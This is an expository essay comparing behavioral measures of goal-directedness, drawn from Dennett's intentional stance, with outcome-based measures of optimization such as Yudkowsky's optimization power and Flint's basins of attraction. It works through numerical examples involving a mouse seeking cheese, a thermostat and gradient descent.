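# Behavioral Measures of Goal-Directedness Compared with Outcome-Based Measures of Optimization

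## Background: the intentional stance, cybernetics and the terms used here

Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers try to detect, and lately to measure, goal-directedness and optimization in animals and machines. The two properties need separate measures, as the example of a mouse finding cheese shows. A *behavioral measure* of goal-directedness scores how well the pursuit of some goal explains what a system does. For the mouse, this means scoring how well wanting cheese predicts its actions, including which way it turns and whether it would turn the other way if someone moved the cheese. An *outcome-based measure* of optimization scores results, regardless of how the system chose its actions. It can score how improbable a result is, such as how unlikely a mouse wandering at random would be to find the cheese, or how reliably the system reaches the result when something disturbs it.

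In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) reduced the scene to a strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of reaching the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of slipping to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and a mouse that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30.

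Even here the two questions can have different answers. A mouse that turns right, as a cheese-seeker should, goes hungry in three trials out of ten, and one that turns left out of habit eats in three out of ten. On a single trial, an observer who sees only the turn may therefore disagree with one who sees only the meal about which mouse was after cheese. Most of that disagreement disappears over a thousand trials, because the first mouse eats about 700 times and the second about 300. Other systems are harder cases because the two answers still differ however many trials are run.

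### Policies, utilities and bits

A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that maps what a system observes to what it does. "Turn right nine times in ten" is a policy, and a mouse that follows it gets cheese with probability 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, say 1 for cheese and 0 for none. A system maximizes expected utility if it picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers.

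If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 5, the mouse's two options score 12 and 8 instead of 0.70 and 0.30, but right still beats left and every comparison between gambles stays the same. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) states the classical theorem behind this, which von Neumann and Morgenstern proved. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences, does not reverse its preferences abruptly when probabilities change slightly, and does not change its preference between two gambles when the same third gamble is mixed into both. Then some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the gambles exactly as the agent does, and it is unique up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. A utility of 12 therefore means nothing on its own, and a measure that uses utilities must either ignore their scale or fix it by some convention.

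A *probability distribution* lists the possible outcomes with their probabilities, which add up to 1. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The *surprise* of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in *bits* if the logarithm is to base 2. Finding the cheese on the left has a surprise of 3.32 bits, and finding it on the right has a surprise of 0.15 bits. *Entropy* is the average surprise, which for the cheese is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. Some researchers use the natural logarithm, which gives the entropy in *nats*. One bit is about 0.69 nats, so the entropy of the cheese's position is about 0.33 nats.

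Logarithms are convenient because they let us add the surprises of independent events instead of multiplying their probabilities. Two independent events that each have a probability of one half occur together with a probability of one quarter, and their surprises of 1 bit each add up to 2 bits. Logarithms also give a natural measure of how bad a prediction is. An observer who believes the cheese is equally likely to be on either side has an average surprise of 1 bit per trial, compared with 0.47 bits for an observer who knows the true odds. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the true distribution and the believed one.

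Both families of measure use this vocabulary, but behavioral measures apply it to actions and outcome-based measures apply it to results. Suppose the mouse turns right ten times in a row. An observer who expected coin tosses accumulates 10 bits of surprise, while one who reasoned "it wants cheese, so it will turn right nine times in ten" accumulates about 1.5. The difference is evidence about the mouse's policy. Measuring the outcome, which is whether the mouse eats, requires a different comparison. A mouse that chose its direction by coin toss would eat half the time, so a single success counts as one bit of optimization relative to that baseline. Researchers call the baseline the *reference distribution*, meaning the probabilities of outcomes assumed to hold if no optimization were taking place.

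### The three stances and real patterns

People predict one another mostly by attributing beliefs and desires. If they couldn't, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991), human activity would be "just so much Brownian motion". Dennett calls this practice the *intentional stance*. One treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do it. He distinguishes this from the *physical stance*, in which one predicts behavior from the laws of physics and the system's physical makeup, and the *design stance*, in which one assumes that the system will work as designed. The design stance lets people predict that an alarm clock set for seven will ring then, without opening the case.

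Which stance to take is a practical matter. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) works through some of Dennett's examples. Explaining a stone's fall by a wish to reach the ground still leaves its parabolic path unexplained. Newtonian physics explains the path directly, so the wish adds nothing. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network consists mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is much shorter and predicts a good deal. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal take about equally many words to state.

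On this view, attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps predict the system's behavior, and it can do so to different degrees. Dennett estimates that in chess, the intentional stance can usually rule out only ninety percent of the legal moves. If all legal moves were equally likely beforehand and the remaining ones are equally likely afterward, assuming that the opponent wants to win still reduces uncertainty by about 3.3 bits per move.

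Critics answered that useful fictions also predict, which would make goals only a manner of speaking. Peter Smith turned Dennett's comparison of beliefs to centers of gravity against him, arguing that it is strictly false that the pull between the Earth and the Moon involves two point masses, even if the idea is useful for calculation. Fred Dretske objected from the other side that centers of gravity are real. Dennett replied by asking what makes an abstract object worth taking seriously. For contrast, he offered "Dennett's lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which is as exactly defined as any center of gravity but has no use.

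The useful abstractions, unlike the sock center, pick out a pattern in the world, and Dennett defines a pattern by compression. Suppose a picture has 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, and each row runs ten black, ten white and so on, so that five black bars appear. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. A sender could instead send the rule plus a list of the dots that random noise has flipped. If noise flips a quarter of the dots, an efficient code for the exceptions needs about 0.81 bits a dot, or some 730 in all, and the message is still shorter than 900 bits after adding the rule. If noise flips half of them, the rule saves nothing and the bars disappear. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the verbatim copy, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Other creatures may fail to see the bars, and a human reader would miss them if the dots came as a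 string of hexadecimal digits, but the shorter description would still exist.

The mouse's record passes the same test. Listing a hundred turns one by one takes 100 bits. If ninety of them went toward the cheese, someone who knows where the cheese was can reconstruct the record from a short sentence, "toward the cheese, with ten exceptions", and about 47 bits that list the exceptions.

*Real Patterns* explains in a footnote that sending a name for each picture instead of the picture itself saves nothing, because a system with a name for every possible 900-dot picture needs names 900 bits long. The same problem arises with goals. For any sequence of turns, one can write a utility function that gives 1 to that sequence and 0 to every other. Saying that the system maximizes this function predicts the turns perfectly, but the attribution saves nothing unless the goal is simpler than the record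 it explains. A behavioral measure therefore needs some protection against goals constructed to fit the record.

Two goals may also compress a record equally well, and on this view no deeper fact would then settle which was the real one. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, raises a different doubt. People see purpose from an early age, even where there is none, and the processes that biologists have classed as goal-directed (a salmon's return to its stream, a tadpole's growth into a frog) may have little in common except that they seem purposeful to us. One of his examples, taken from the psychologist Louise Barrett, is the Portia spider, which detours around obstacles while hunting and loses sight of its prey on the way. Experiments showed that the spiders steer by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of vision, although they appear to have planned the route.

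The spider is a weaker objection to the compression test than it may seem. If the rule about lines predicts more of the detours in fewer words than the plan does, the test favors the rule. The two descriptions will differ in their predictions for scenes that experimenters have altered. The case does show that a goal can look like a good explanation when nobody has a rival explanation to compare it with.

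### Purpose as steering by feedback

Outcome-based measures have an older origin in engineering. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed studying any object, living or not, by its output and how that output relates to its input, without considering its inner structure. The essay grew out of war work, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. Wiener, a mathematician, and Bigelow, an engineer, had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The essay helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in both machines and animals.

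The essay classifies behavior through a series of yes-or-no distinctions. Behavior is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, so the motion of a thrown stone is passive. Active behavior is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. A roulette wheel is designed to behave purposelessly. A clock serves its designer's purpose and moves in an orderly way, but it does not move toward a final condition. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does, and Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines intrinsically purposeful.

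"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) restricts the word *teleological* to purposeful behavior controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal is used to correct the behavior. Suppose a torpedo points 8 degrees off its target and corrects half the error it senses at each step. Its error in degrees is then 8, 4, 2, 1. If it instead corrects by two and a half times the error, the sequence is 8, −12, 18, −27, and the torpedo swings wider at every step. The essay describes this failure in a machine that chases a moving light, and compares it with the movements of patients who have cerebellar disease. When asked to lift a glass of water to the mouth, such a patient moves the hand in growing oscillations until the water spills.

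Some purposeful behavior has no feedback. A snake's strike at a frog, for example, is too fast for feedback from the frog to change it. Behavior with feedback may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be, which takes first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

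Rosenblueth and colleagues called their definition of purposeful behavior "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but kept it because the concept was useful. The vagueness comes from the words "may be interpreted", which bring an interpreter into the definition decades before anyone spoke of an intentional stance. Feedback is the more precise part of their account, and later cybernetics built on that part.

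W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, treated the idea more mathematically and with less reference to purpose. His homeostat, a machine of the late 1940s, had four electrically coupled units, each with a needle that had to stay near the middle of its range. When a needle strayed too far, a switch repeatedly changed that unit's settings at random until the whole machine came to rest. The machine could recover even after Ashby reversed one of its connections, because it started trying new settings whenever the current ones stopped working.

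In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby stated a limit on all such regulation, the law of requisite variety. Suppose eight different disturbances can strike a system, its regulator has only two responses, and any two disturbances met with the same response lead to different outcomes. The regulator then cannot reduce the possible outcomes to fewer than four. In logarithms, 3 bits of disturbance minus 1 bit of response leaves at least 2 bits of variety in the outcome. Regulation here means reducing the set of possible outcomes, and the calculation does not depend on what the regulator believes or wants.

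### The objections of 1950 and the replies

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticized many parts of the 1943 essay in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noted that its definition of behavior covers a static object with other things moving around it, and that it never defines "correlation". Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior* that there seemed to be "little, if anything, in our paper" that he accepted. Most of that exchange is now of historical interest, but some of the difficulties in it remain.

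One problem is the missing goal, since feedback needs signals from the target and some targets do not exist. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, follows this problem from the 1950 exchange through the later literature and mentions scientists who search for an element that does not exist. No signal can come from that element, yet the search surely has a goal. The mouse is in the same position if somebody has removed the cheese.

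Several goals can also fit the same behavior. If the behavior never reaches its goal, observers can't tell what the goal was. Tugby gives the example of his baby son crying at night while the parents sleep through it. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle. The problem remains even when the behavior succeeds, since a mouse that turns right and eats cheese may have been after the cheese or the right-hand square. If a goal is identified with a pattern of behavior, there seems to be no further fact about which goal it was for more evidence to reveal.

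Taylor also gave the example of a pendulum. It returns to its lowest point after a gust of wind disturbs it, much as a steered system returns to its course.

Rosenblueth and Wiener held that purposefulness comes in degrees, and that one finds a system's goal by experiment, placing it in different situations and watching whether it still heads for the supposed goal. They resisted the suggestion that a machine's goal is merely its maker's, since a weapon may pursue targets its designers never intended. They seem to have been willing to count even very simple systems as purposeful, and gave a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. This is surprising because they had earlier, with others, used roulette as the model of purposelessness, although that wheel was presumably fair.

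Later defenders wanted to exclude the pendulum. Ernest Nagel, building on the work of Gerd Sommerhoff and others, required a goal-directed system's behavior to be *plastic*, able to reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points, and *persistent*, able to compensate for changes that would otherwise prevent the goal. Pendulums and marbles in bowls pass both tests, so he added that the variables governing the system must be independent of one another. For example, a steam engine's speed and the spread of its governor's arms are independent when the two are not connected. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives counterexamples to successive versions of this condition. In one, a magnet beneath a steel pendulum bob adds a second, independent force restoring it to rest, but does not give the pendulum a goal. His case is strong against anyone who wants a sharp boundary,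 but has less force against someone who, like Rosenblueth and Wiener, is willing to give the pendulum a low score.

When a system never reaches its goal, the standard account identifies the goal by what the system would have done in other circumstances. Suppose a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door and nobody comes. On this account, its goal was to get out because it would have left if the door had opened. Tugby reports an objection by Lowell Nissen, in which there is a deep freeze outside and the dog would decide to stay in once it felt the cold on its nose. The counterfactual then gives the wrong goal. One can add "provided the dog's goal did not change", but this uses the idea of a goal to define a goal.

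The other answer depends on what is inside the system. Frederick Adams proposed that a feedback system works from an inner representation of its target, such as the position of a thermostat's dial, which exists even if the target state never comes about. Critics doubt that a thermostat represents anything to itself. Okasha still thinks some kind of inner representation is the most promising candidate for what goal-directed processes have in common, and concludes that behavior alone leaves the goal heavily underdetermined. If he is right, any measure based only on behavior has this problem.

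### Which tradition feeds which measures

Behavioral measures descend mainly from the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues explicitly draw on it, turning the physical and intentional stances into two probability models and comparing how well each predicts the same sequence of actions. Missing goals cause little trouble for such measures, because the measures predict actions rather than outcomes. A mouse that turns right toward cheese that is no longer there still behaves as a cheese-seeker would. Underdetermination is a serious problem, and a worse one than Taylor considered, because an observer usually has to guess the system's beliefs as well as its goal. Levine notes that the same behavior is consistent with many pairings of the two. For example, a mouse that turns right may want cheese and expect it on the right, or hate cheese and expect it on the left.

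Outcome-based measures of robustness come from cybernetics, most directly from the ideas of plasticity and persistence. Nagel treated goal-directedness as a matter of degree that depends on the range of disturbances a system can absorb, which is close to a definition of robustness. In Alex Flint's more recent account, which Kenton and colleagues quote, an optimizing system moves "predictably towards a small set of target configurations". The examples used in the old objections are scored the other way round here. A search for something nonexistent scores zero because it never reaches its target, while the pendulum gets a positive score. Underdetermination matters less because the person measuring specifies the target beforehand. Measures of improbability are less closely tied to cybernetics. They draw more on information theory than on feedback, and their nearest link to the tradition is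 Ashby's counting of outcomes.

The traditions match the families only roughly. The cybernetic definition of purpose referred to an interpreter from the start, and the causal test of agency that Kenton and colleagues propose draws on both traditions. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, and they describe this definition as an alternative to, or an elaboration of, both older accounts. It takes from the intentional stance the idea that an agent acts for reasons, and from cybernetics the idea that an agent adjusts when circumstances change. Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, and lets the mouse learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will start turning left. A mouse that likes the right-hand square will keep turning right, but it will switch if the experimenter changes the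 ice so that three steps in four slip the wrong way. A mouse that turns right out of habit will keep doing so in both cases.

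## Measuring how improbable an outcome is

One way to score an outcome is to ask how rarely chance would do as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, proposed such a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a reference distribution over them. To score an outcome, one adds up the reference probabilities of all the outcomes at least as good, including the outcome itself, and takes the negative logarithm to base 2. The result is the outcome's *optimization power*, in bits:

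OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and a system reaches the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, with a total probability of 1/4, so the system scores 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits, the fourth best 1 bit and the worst 0. Each further bit halves the probability of doing as well by chance. This probability includes any outcomes tied with the one reached. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) gives the example of three coin tosses ranked by the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1 bit, because four of the eight sequences contain at least two.

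If the set of outcomes is finite, one could count them instead of using probabilities, but the score would then depend on how the outcomes are listed. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) imagined a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a vast number in which they break, each in a different way. Anyone who prefers that the laws hold would get a very high score without doing anything. Using probabilities instead of counts reduces that score to nearly zero, because the outcomes in which the laws break are almost impossible.

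Yudkowsky interprets the number as the surprise of an observer who believes no optimizer is present, so a high score should be evidence that there is one. A commenter objected that this repeats a known fallacy about p-values. If any optimizer would have reached at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct, because detecting an optimizer requires comparing how probable the actual result is with an optimizer and without one. The score gives only partial information about the second probability and none about the first.

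The measure also needs a way to choose the ranking, because any sequence of thirty coin tosses scores 30 bits on a ranking that puts that sequence first. Yudkowsky uses a compression test much like Dennett's to rule out goals made up to fit the record. For example, if a coin always lands heads, the description "it wants heads" is no improvement on "it always lands heads". The original outcome-based measure therefore came with a behavioral test for whether to attribute a goal at all.

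### From outcomes to policies

A policy usually has several possible outcomes, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines a policy's score as the average of the outcomes' scores, weighted by their probability under the policy. In the example with eight outcomes, a policy that reaches the best half the time and the fourth best half the time scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 bits, the same as one that always reaches the second best. Yudkowsky had suggested scoring a plan by the share of all possible plans with an expected utility at least as high. A plan that only one in a thousand can match then scores about 10 bits, but this method needs a utility function and a distribution over plans.

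Averaging gives a system that acts at random a score above zero. The eight outcomes score 3, 2, 1.42, 1, 0.68, 0.42, 0.19 and 0 bits, so a system that picks among them with equal probability averages 1.09 bits. With a very large number of equally likely outcomes, the average approaches 1.44 bits, or one nat. Only a system that always reaches the worst outcome averages zero.

The bits don't always add up across independent tasks, either. Suppose a system faces the eight outcomes twice, values them at 0 to 7, and cares about the total. Reaching the second best both times gives a total of 12. Six of the 64 possible pairs do at least that well, so the joint score is 3.4 bits rather than 2 + 2. (Two best outcomes do score 3 + 3 = 6.)

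### Adding utilities

The measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, so the second best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. As a result, a policy with lower expected utility can score higher. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. A policy that always reaches the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A policy that reaches the best outcome half the time and the worst half the time has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits on average.

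Altair replied in the post's discussion that optimization just means moving up an ordering, and that only agents need utilities because they must choose between gambles, such as a 70 percent chance of something good and a 60 percent chance of something better. This position is consistent as long as one scores only single outcomes. But averaging the bits over a policy already assigns numerical values to gambles, and the example shows that these may differ from the system's own values.

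*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries a repair. Instead of asking what share of the reference probability lies on outcomes at least as good as the one reached, it asks what share of the expected utility comes from them, with utility measured from the worst outcome:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ P(y)(u(y) − u_worst) over outcomes y at least as good as x ÷ the same sum over all outcomes ]

Multiplying the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant leaves this score unchanged. If the eight outcomes have utilities 0 through 7, the total is 28 and the two best outcomes account for 13 of it, so the second best scores log₂(28/13) = 1.11 bits.

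Adding a ninth outcome worth −1,000,000 cancels the repair, even though that outcome has probability zero. Every outcome that can happen is then about a million above the worst, so the differences among them hardly affect the score, and the second best rises back to Yudkowsky's original value of 2.00 bits. The post mentions this problem but wrongly predicts that the score will fall arbitrarily low.

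The formula also fails in the case that motivated it. Among three equally likely outcomes, the second best now scores zero whatever its utility, because the worst contributes nothing to the total. The best outcome scores 0.93 bits if the utilities are 0, 9 and 10, but only 0.14 bits if they are 0, 1 and 10, so a system gets less credit for the best outcome when the alternatives are worse. One commenter proposed measuring utility from what happens by default instead of from the worst outcome, but that makes the sum in the denominator zero.

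### Utility as description length

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) connects utilities to bits differently, through codes. An efficient code gives short codewords to probable outcomes and long ones to improbable outcomes, as Morse code gives a single dot to the letter e. The length of each codeword equals the outcome's surprise in bits. Wentworth uses a code built for a model that deliberately assigns high probability to the outcomes somebody wants, whether or not they are likely. If somebody wants a finished house where there is now a pile of lumber, building it shortens the codeword needed to describe the world.

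Any utility function u over finitely many outcomes yields such a model. Each outcome x gets probability 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes. The codeword for x then has length log₂ Z − u(x). Since Z is fixed, minimizing the average codeword length is the same as maximizing expected utility.

If four outcomes have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, the corresponding powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which sum to 15, and the codewords are 3.91, 2.91, 1.91 and 0.91 bits long. Moving from the worst outcome to the best saves 3 bits. Doubling the utilities leaves the preferences unchanged, but the codeword lengths become 6.41, 4.41, 2.41 and 0.41 bits, and the same move saves 6 bits. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out, the savings are just differences in utility, so their scale is also arbitrary. Wentworth's equivalence is exact, but it does not provide a unit for comparing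 optimization between systems.

It does split the objective into two parts. The average codeword length equals the entropy of the outcomes plus their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the desired model, so a maximizer makes the world more predictable and more like the model, though these aims can conflict. In the first example, matching the model exactly, with probabilities of 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15, gives an average codeword length of 1.64 bits, while always reaching the best outcome gives 0.91. Utility maximization therefore means making the world resemble a model only when entropy cannot change. Wentworth shows that one can always rewrite the problem to keep entropy fixed by adding variables that absorb the difference.

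### What the conditions leave

An August 2023 sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* lists six exact conditions that a good utility-based measure would have to satisfy when comparing the distribution a policy produces with a default distribution. The score should vary continuously with the probabilities and utilities. Multiplying the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them should not change it. It should be zero when the policy leaves expected utility at its default level, and policies with higher expected utility should score higher. If a system picks between two policies by lottery, its score should be the average of their scores, weighted by the lottery's probabilities. This last condition makes it possible to score single outcomes and then average the scores. A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should be interesting and not weird.

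The sequel proves that a measure meets the six exact conditions only if it is expected utility, shifted so that the default scores zero and scaled by some convention. One convention is to divide the gain over the default by the standard deviation of utility under the default, which has the advantage that impossible outcomes don't affect the result. Another is to divide by the largest possible gain, so that the second best of eight outcomes worth 0 to 7 scores 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. A commenter on the earlier post had proposed both conventions and advised abandoning bits as the unit altogether.

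The result, often described as an impossibility, is mainly a conflict with the informal seventh condition, because rescaling expected utility adds no information. A strict impossibility also arises if a utility function that values everything equally is allowed. Shrinking any other utility function toward this one leaves its score unchanged, so continuity forces that score to be zero. Excluding the constant utility function removes the contradiction.

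Yudkowsky's measure meets the two conditions on rescaling and the one on averaging, and fails the rest. The lottery leaves expected utility unchanged but averages 1.09 bits instead of zero, and the policy that scored 0.58 has a higher expected utility than the one that scored 0.79. The score also changes abruptly when outcomes become tied. If the third-best outcome improves until it ties with the second best, the score for reaching the second best drops from 2 bits to 1.42.

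The sequel's own proposal, which it credits to the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, drops averaging and scores a policy by the smallest change to the default distribution that would give at least as much expected utility as the policy did. A policy that changes much of the world for a small benefit therefore scores only as high as the small change that would have been enough. If the policy lowers expected utility, its score is negative, with a magnitude equal to the smallest change that would restore the default level.

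The sequel measures disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a good outcome and a bad one are equally likely by default. Raising the good one's probability to 3/4 scores 0.21 bits, raising it to 0.99 scores 2.33, and making it certain scores infinity. The last score is infinite because the sequel measures the divergence of the default from the new distribution. If the divergence were measured in the opposite direction, certain success would score 1 bit, as it does on Yudkowsky's measure. The sequel allows for other notions of disturbance, and the choice seems to matter a lot for strong optimizers.

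One reader questioned the conditions, asking why someone who wants money and gets away with an armed robbery should count as optimizing less than someone who takes a menial job that may pay more, when the robbery is harder to pull off. The reply was that one may want to count only useful optimization. That is a choice about what "optimization" should mean, and Yudkowsky's measure doesn't settle it either, since difficulty raises the score only if it makes good outcomes rare under the reference distribution.

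### Choosing the reference distribution

Choosing a different reference distribution can change a score by any amount. Suppose a program has to print a whole number, the lower the better, and it prints 0. If the printer can print up to ten digits and the reference distribution makes every number equally likely, the program scores 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, the same trivial solution scores 66 bits.

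Altair gives the example of a rocket carrying samples home from another planet. One could assume that the samples might end up anywhere between the planets, anywhere the rocket's fuel could take them, or on any orbit that passes through the launch site with the right energy. A safe arrival becomes less surprising as one assumes more. Altair concludes that no single choice is objective and that the choice depends on what one wants to measure against. A critic in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, however, held that finding the right default distribution "is the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but a reference distribution that reflects this already contains most of what one hoped to learn about difficulty.

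The reference distribution describes a world without the optimizer, not the observer's actual beliefs. This answers another objection, that if the score measures surprise, someone who wrote an optimization algorithm and knows where it will end up should conclude that it does not optimize. If an untidy room would become tidy by itself with probability 1/2048, a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits, however well its designer can predict it. An observer who grows more certain that the room would otherwise have stayed untidy gives the robot a higher score.

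Critics answered that only one course of events actually happens, so the alternative exists only in somebody's mind. One defender offered to run a controlled experiment instead of discussing alternatives, preparing the same messy room twice and putting the robot in only one. I find this convincing for cases like a robot in a room.

Checking a score of 11 bits by experiment takes thousands of trials without the robot, and checking 40 bits would take around a trillion. For strong optimizers, the reference probability therefore has to come from a model.

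It can also be unclear what removing the optimizer means. Suppose a friend drives a visitor to the airport through ten intersections, each with three ways to go, and only one route leads there. The friend scores 15.8 bits compared with a driver who turns at random, but the score is infinite compared with a parked car that has no driver. To make the first comparison, the visitor must already have identified the friend's choices as the part of the world to randomize. The measure can therefore be used to quantify how much a known optimizer achieved, but it is much less useful for finding one.

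### Effort and wealth

Suppose one button produces the best possible world and another, equally easy to press, produces a taco. If the reference distribution covers all possible worlds, the first outcome scores vastly more bits. A critic of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* took this to show that the measure leaves out how a system reached its result. The gap shrinks if the reference distribution includes the buttons. If someone presses one at random, each outcome has probability 1/2, so the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0.

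Yudkowsky distinguished optimization power from effort and impressiveness from the start. He noted that people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even ones a chimpanzee would never find. He used Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to show that effort depends on the point of view, since its programmers did their work once but the computer has to optimize anew in every game.

The economist Robin Hanson asked how the measure differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits of optimization in an arbitrary domain, and in an essay the next day he proposed dividing optimization by the resources used. Hanson's point therefore counts against using the measure to define intelligence. A measure of results should give rich people high scores, because they bring about things that would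 otherwise be improbable.

Computing resources raise a similar issue. In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012), one side objected that the measure ignores them, and the other replied that it includes them implicitly. A program that is still calculating when the deadline passes has achieved nothing. But two programs that reach the same outcome in time get the same score, even if one used a thousand times as much memory. Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) suggests reserving the term "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. It also proposes subtracting from a system's score the average it reaches from other starting points, so that it gets no credit for improvements that happen by default.

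### Bits of information about the environment

Some recent formal work uses bits to study what a successful policy reveals about its surroundings. The basic idea comes from an older theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd. Suppose a coin is equally likely to lie heads or tails up, and a system can either turn it over or leave it alone. A policy that acts without observing the coin cannot reduce the coin's 1 bit of entropy. A system that always gets the coin to end heads up removes the whole bit, so its actions must carry at least 1 bit of information about the coin's starting side.

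Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove that in an environment with n states and m actions, a deterministic policy that is optimal for some non-constant reward carries exactly n log m bits of information about the environment. They assume that all the ways in which actions might lead from state to state are equally likely beforehand. With ten states and four actions, the policy carries 20 bits. This figure is the same for every such reward, whether good outcomes are common or rare, so it cannot replace a score for how improbable an outcome is.

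## Measuring how robustly a system reaches its target

An improbability score does not measure how narrowly a system succeeded. The robot that tidies a room scores 11 bits even if a closed door would have stopped it. In 2020 Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition of optimization that accounts for such obstacles. An *optimizing system* tends to move from any of a broad set of starting configurations, the *basin of attraction*, to a small set of target configurations, the *target set*, even if something disturbs it on the way. Both ideas come from the mathematics of dynamical systems, where the target set is called an *attractor*. A configuration describes everything in the system, so a robot and the room it tidies count as one system.

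### Basin, target and disturbance

Flint begins with a program that computes √2 by finding the lowest point of (x² − 2)². It starts from a guess of 1 and repeatedly steps downhill. With steps of 0.05 times the slope, the guesses are 1, 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410 and 1.413. If someone overwrites the guess with 0.5 while the program is running, it will still reach 1.414, but it will take longer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

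Flint puts every number the variable can hold into the basin, but the basin is smaller than that. The function also has a minimum at −√2, and the program ends up there if someone changes the guess to −1. At 0 the slope is zero and the program gets stuck. From a guess of 10, the program overshoots so far that later guesses grow without limit.

Physical systems can qualify too. If we seal a team of builders in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint, they will build a house, and if someone removes a few walls overnight, they will replace them. A tree grows to full size from a seed or a sapling, and may sprout a new trunk after somebody cuts it down. Billiard balls fail because moving one while they are in motion changes where they stop. A satellite fails because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it. One of Flint's readers pointed out that the satellite passes if the target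 is "scrap on the Earth's surface", since air drag eventually brings most satellites down. Whether a system passes therefore depends on the chosen target.

The condition about disturbances is redundant if the configuration includes everything about the system. In that case, as another reader argued, a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin just gives it a new starting point. But in practice people describe a system by a few variables, such as the temperature of a room, and a disturbance may break something those variables leave out.

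### Turning the definition into numbers

Suppose a room cools by itself when its heater is off, and a thermostat controls the heater so that the room goes from any starting temperature between 0 and 40 degrees to between 19.5 and 20.5. The basin is 40 degrees wide and the target 1 degree, so the heater narrows the range by a factor of 40, or log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits. Yudkowsky's measure gives the same score for reaching the target if all temperatures from 0 to 40 are equally likely beforehand.

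The other natural measure is how large a disturbance the system can recover from. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths, 2015) defines the *stability threshold* as the shortest distance from the attractor to the edge of its basin. For the heater this is 19.5 degrees, since a room at 19.5 degrees has to cool by that much to reach 0. The table compares this heater with three weaker versions.

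| Heater | Starting temperatures that work | Narrowing | Disturbance it always survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 to 40 | 5.3 bits | up to 19.5 degrees |
| Fails below 15 degrees | 15 to 40 | 4.6 bits | up to 4.5 degrees |
| Shuts down after any sudden change of more than 3 degrees | 0 to 40 | 5.3 bits | up to 3 degrees |
| Has three hours, and the room changes by 2 degrees an hour | 13.5 to 26.5 | 3.7 bits | up to 6 degrees |

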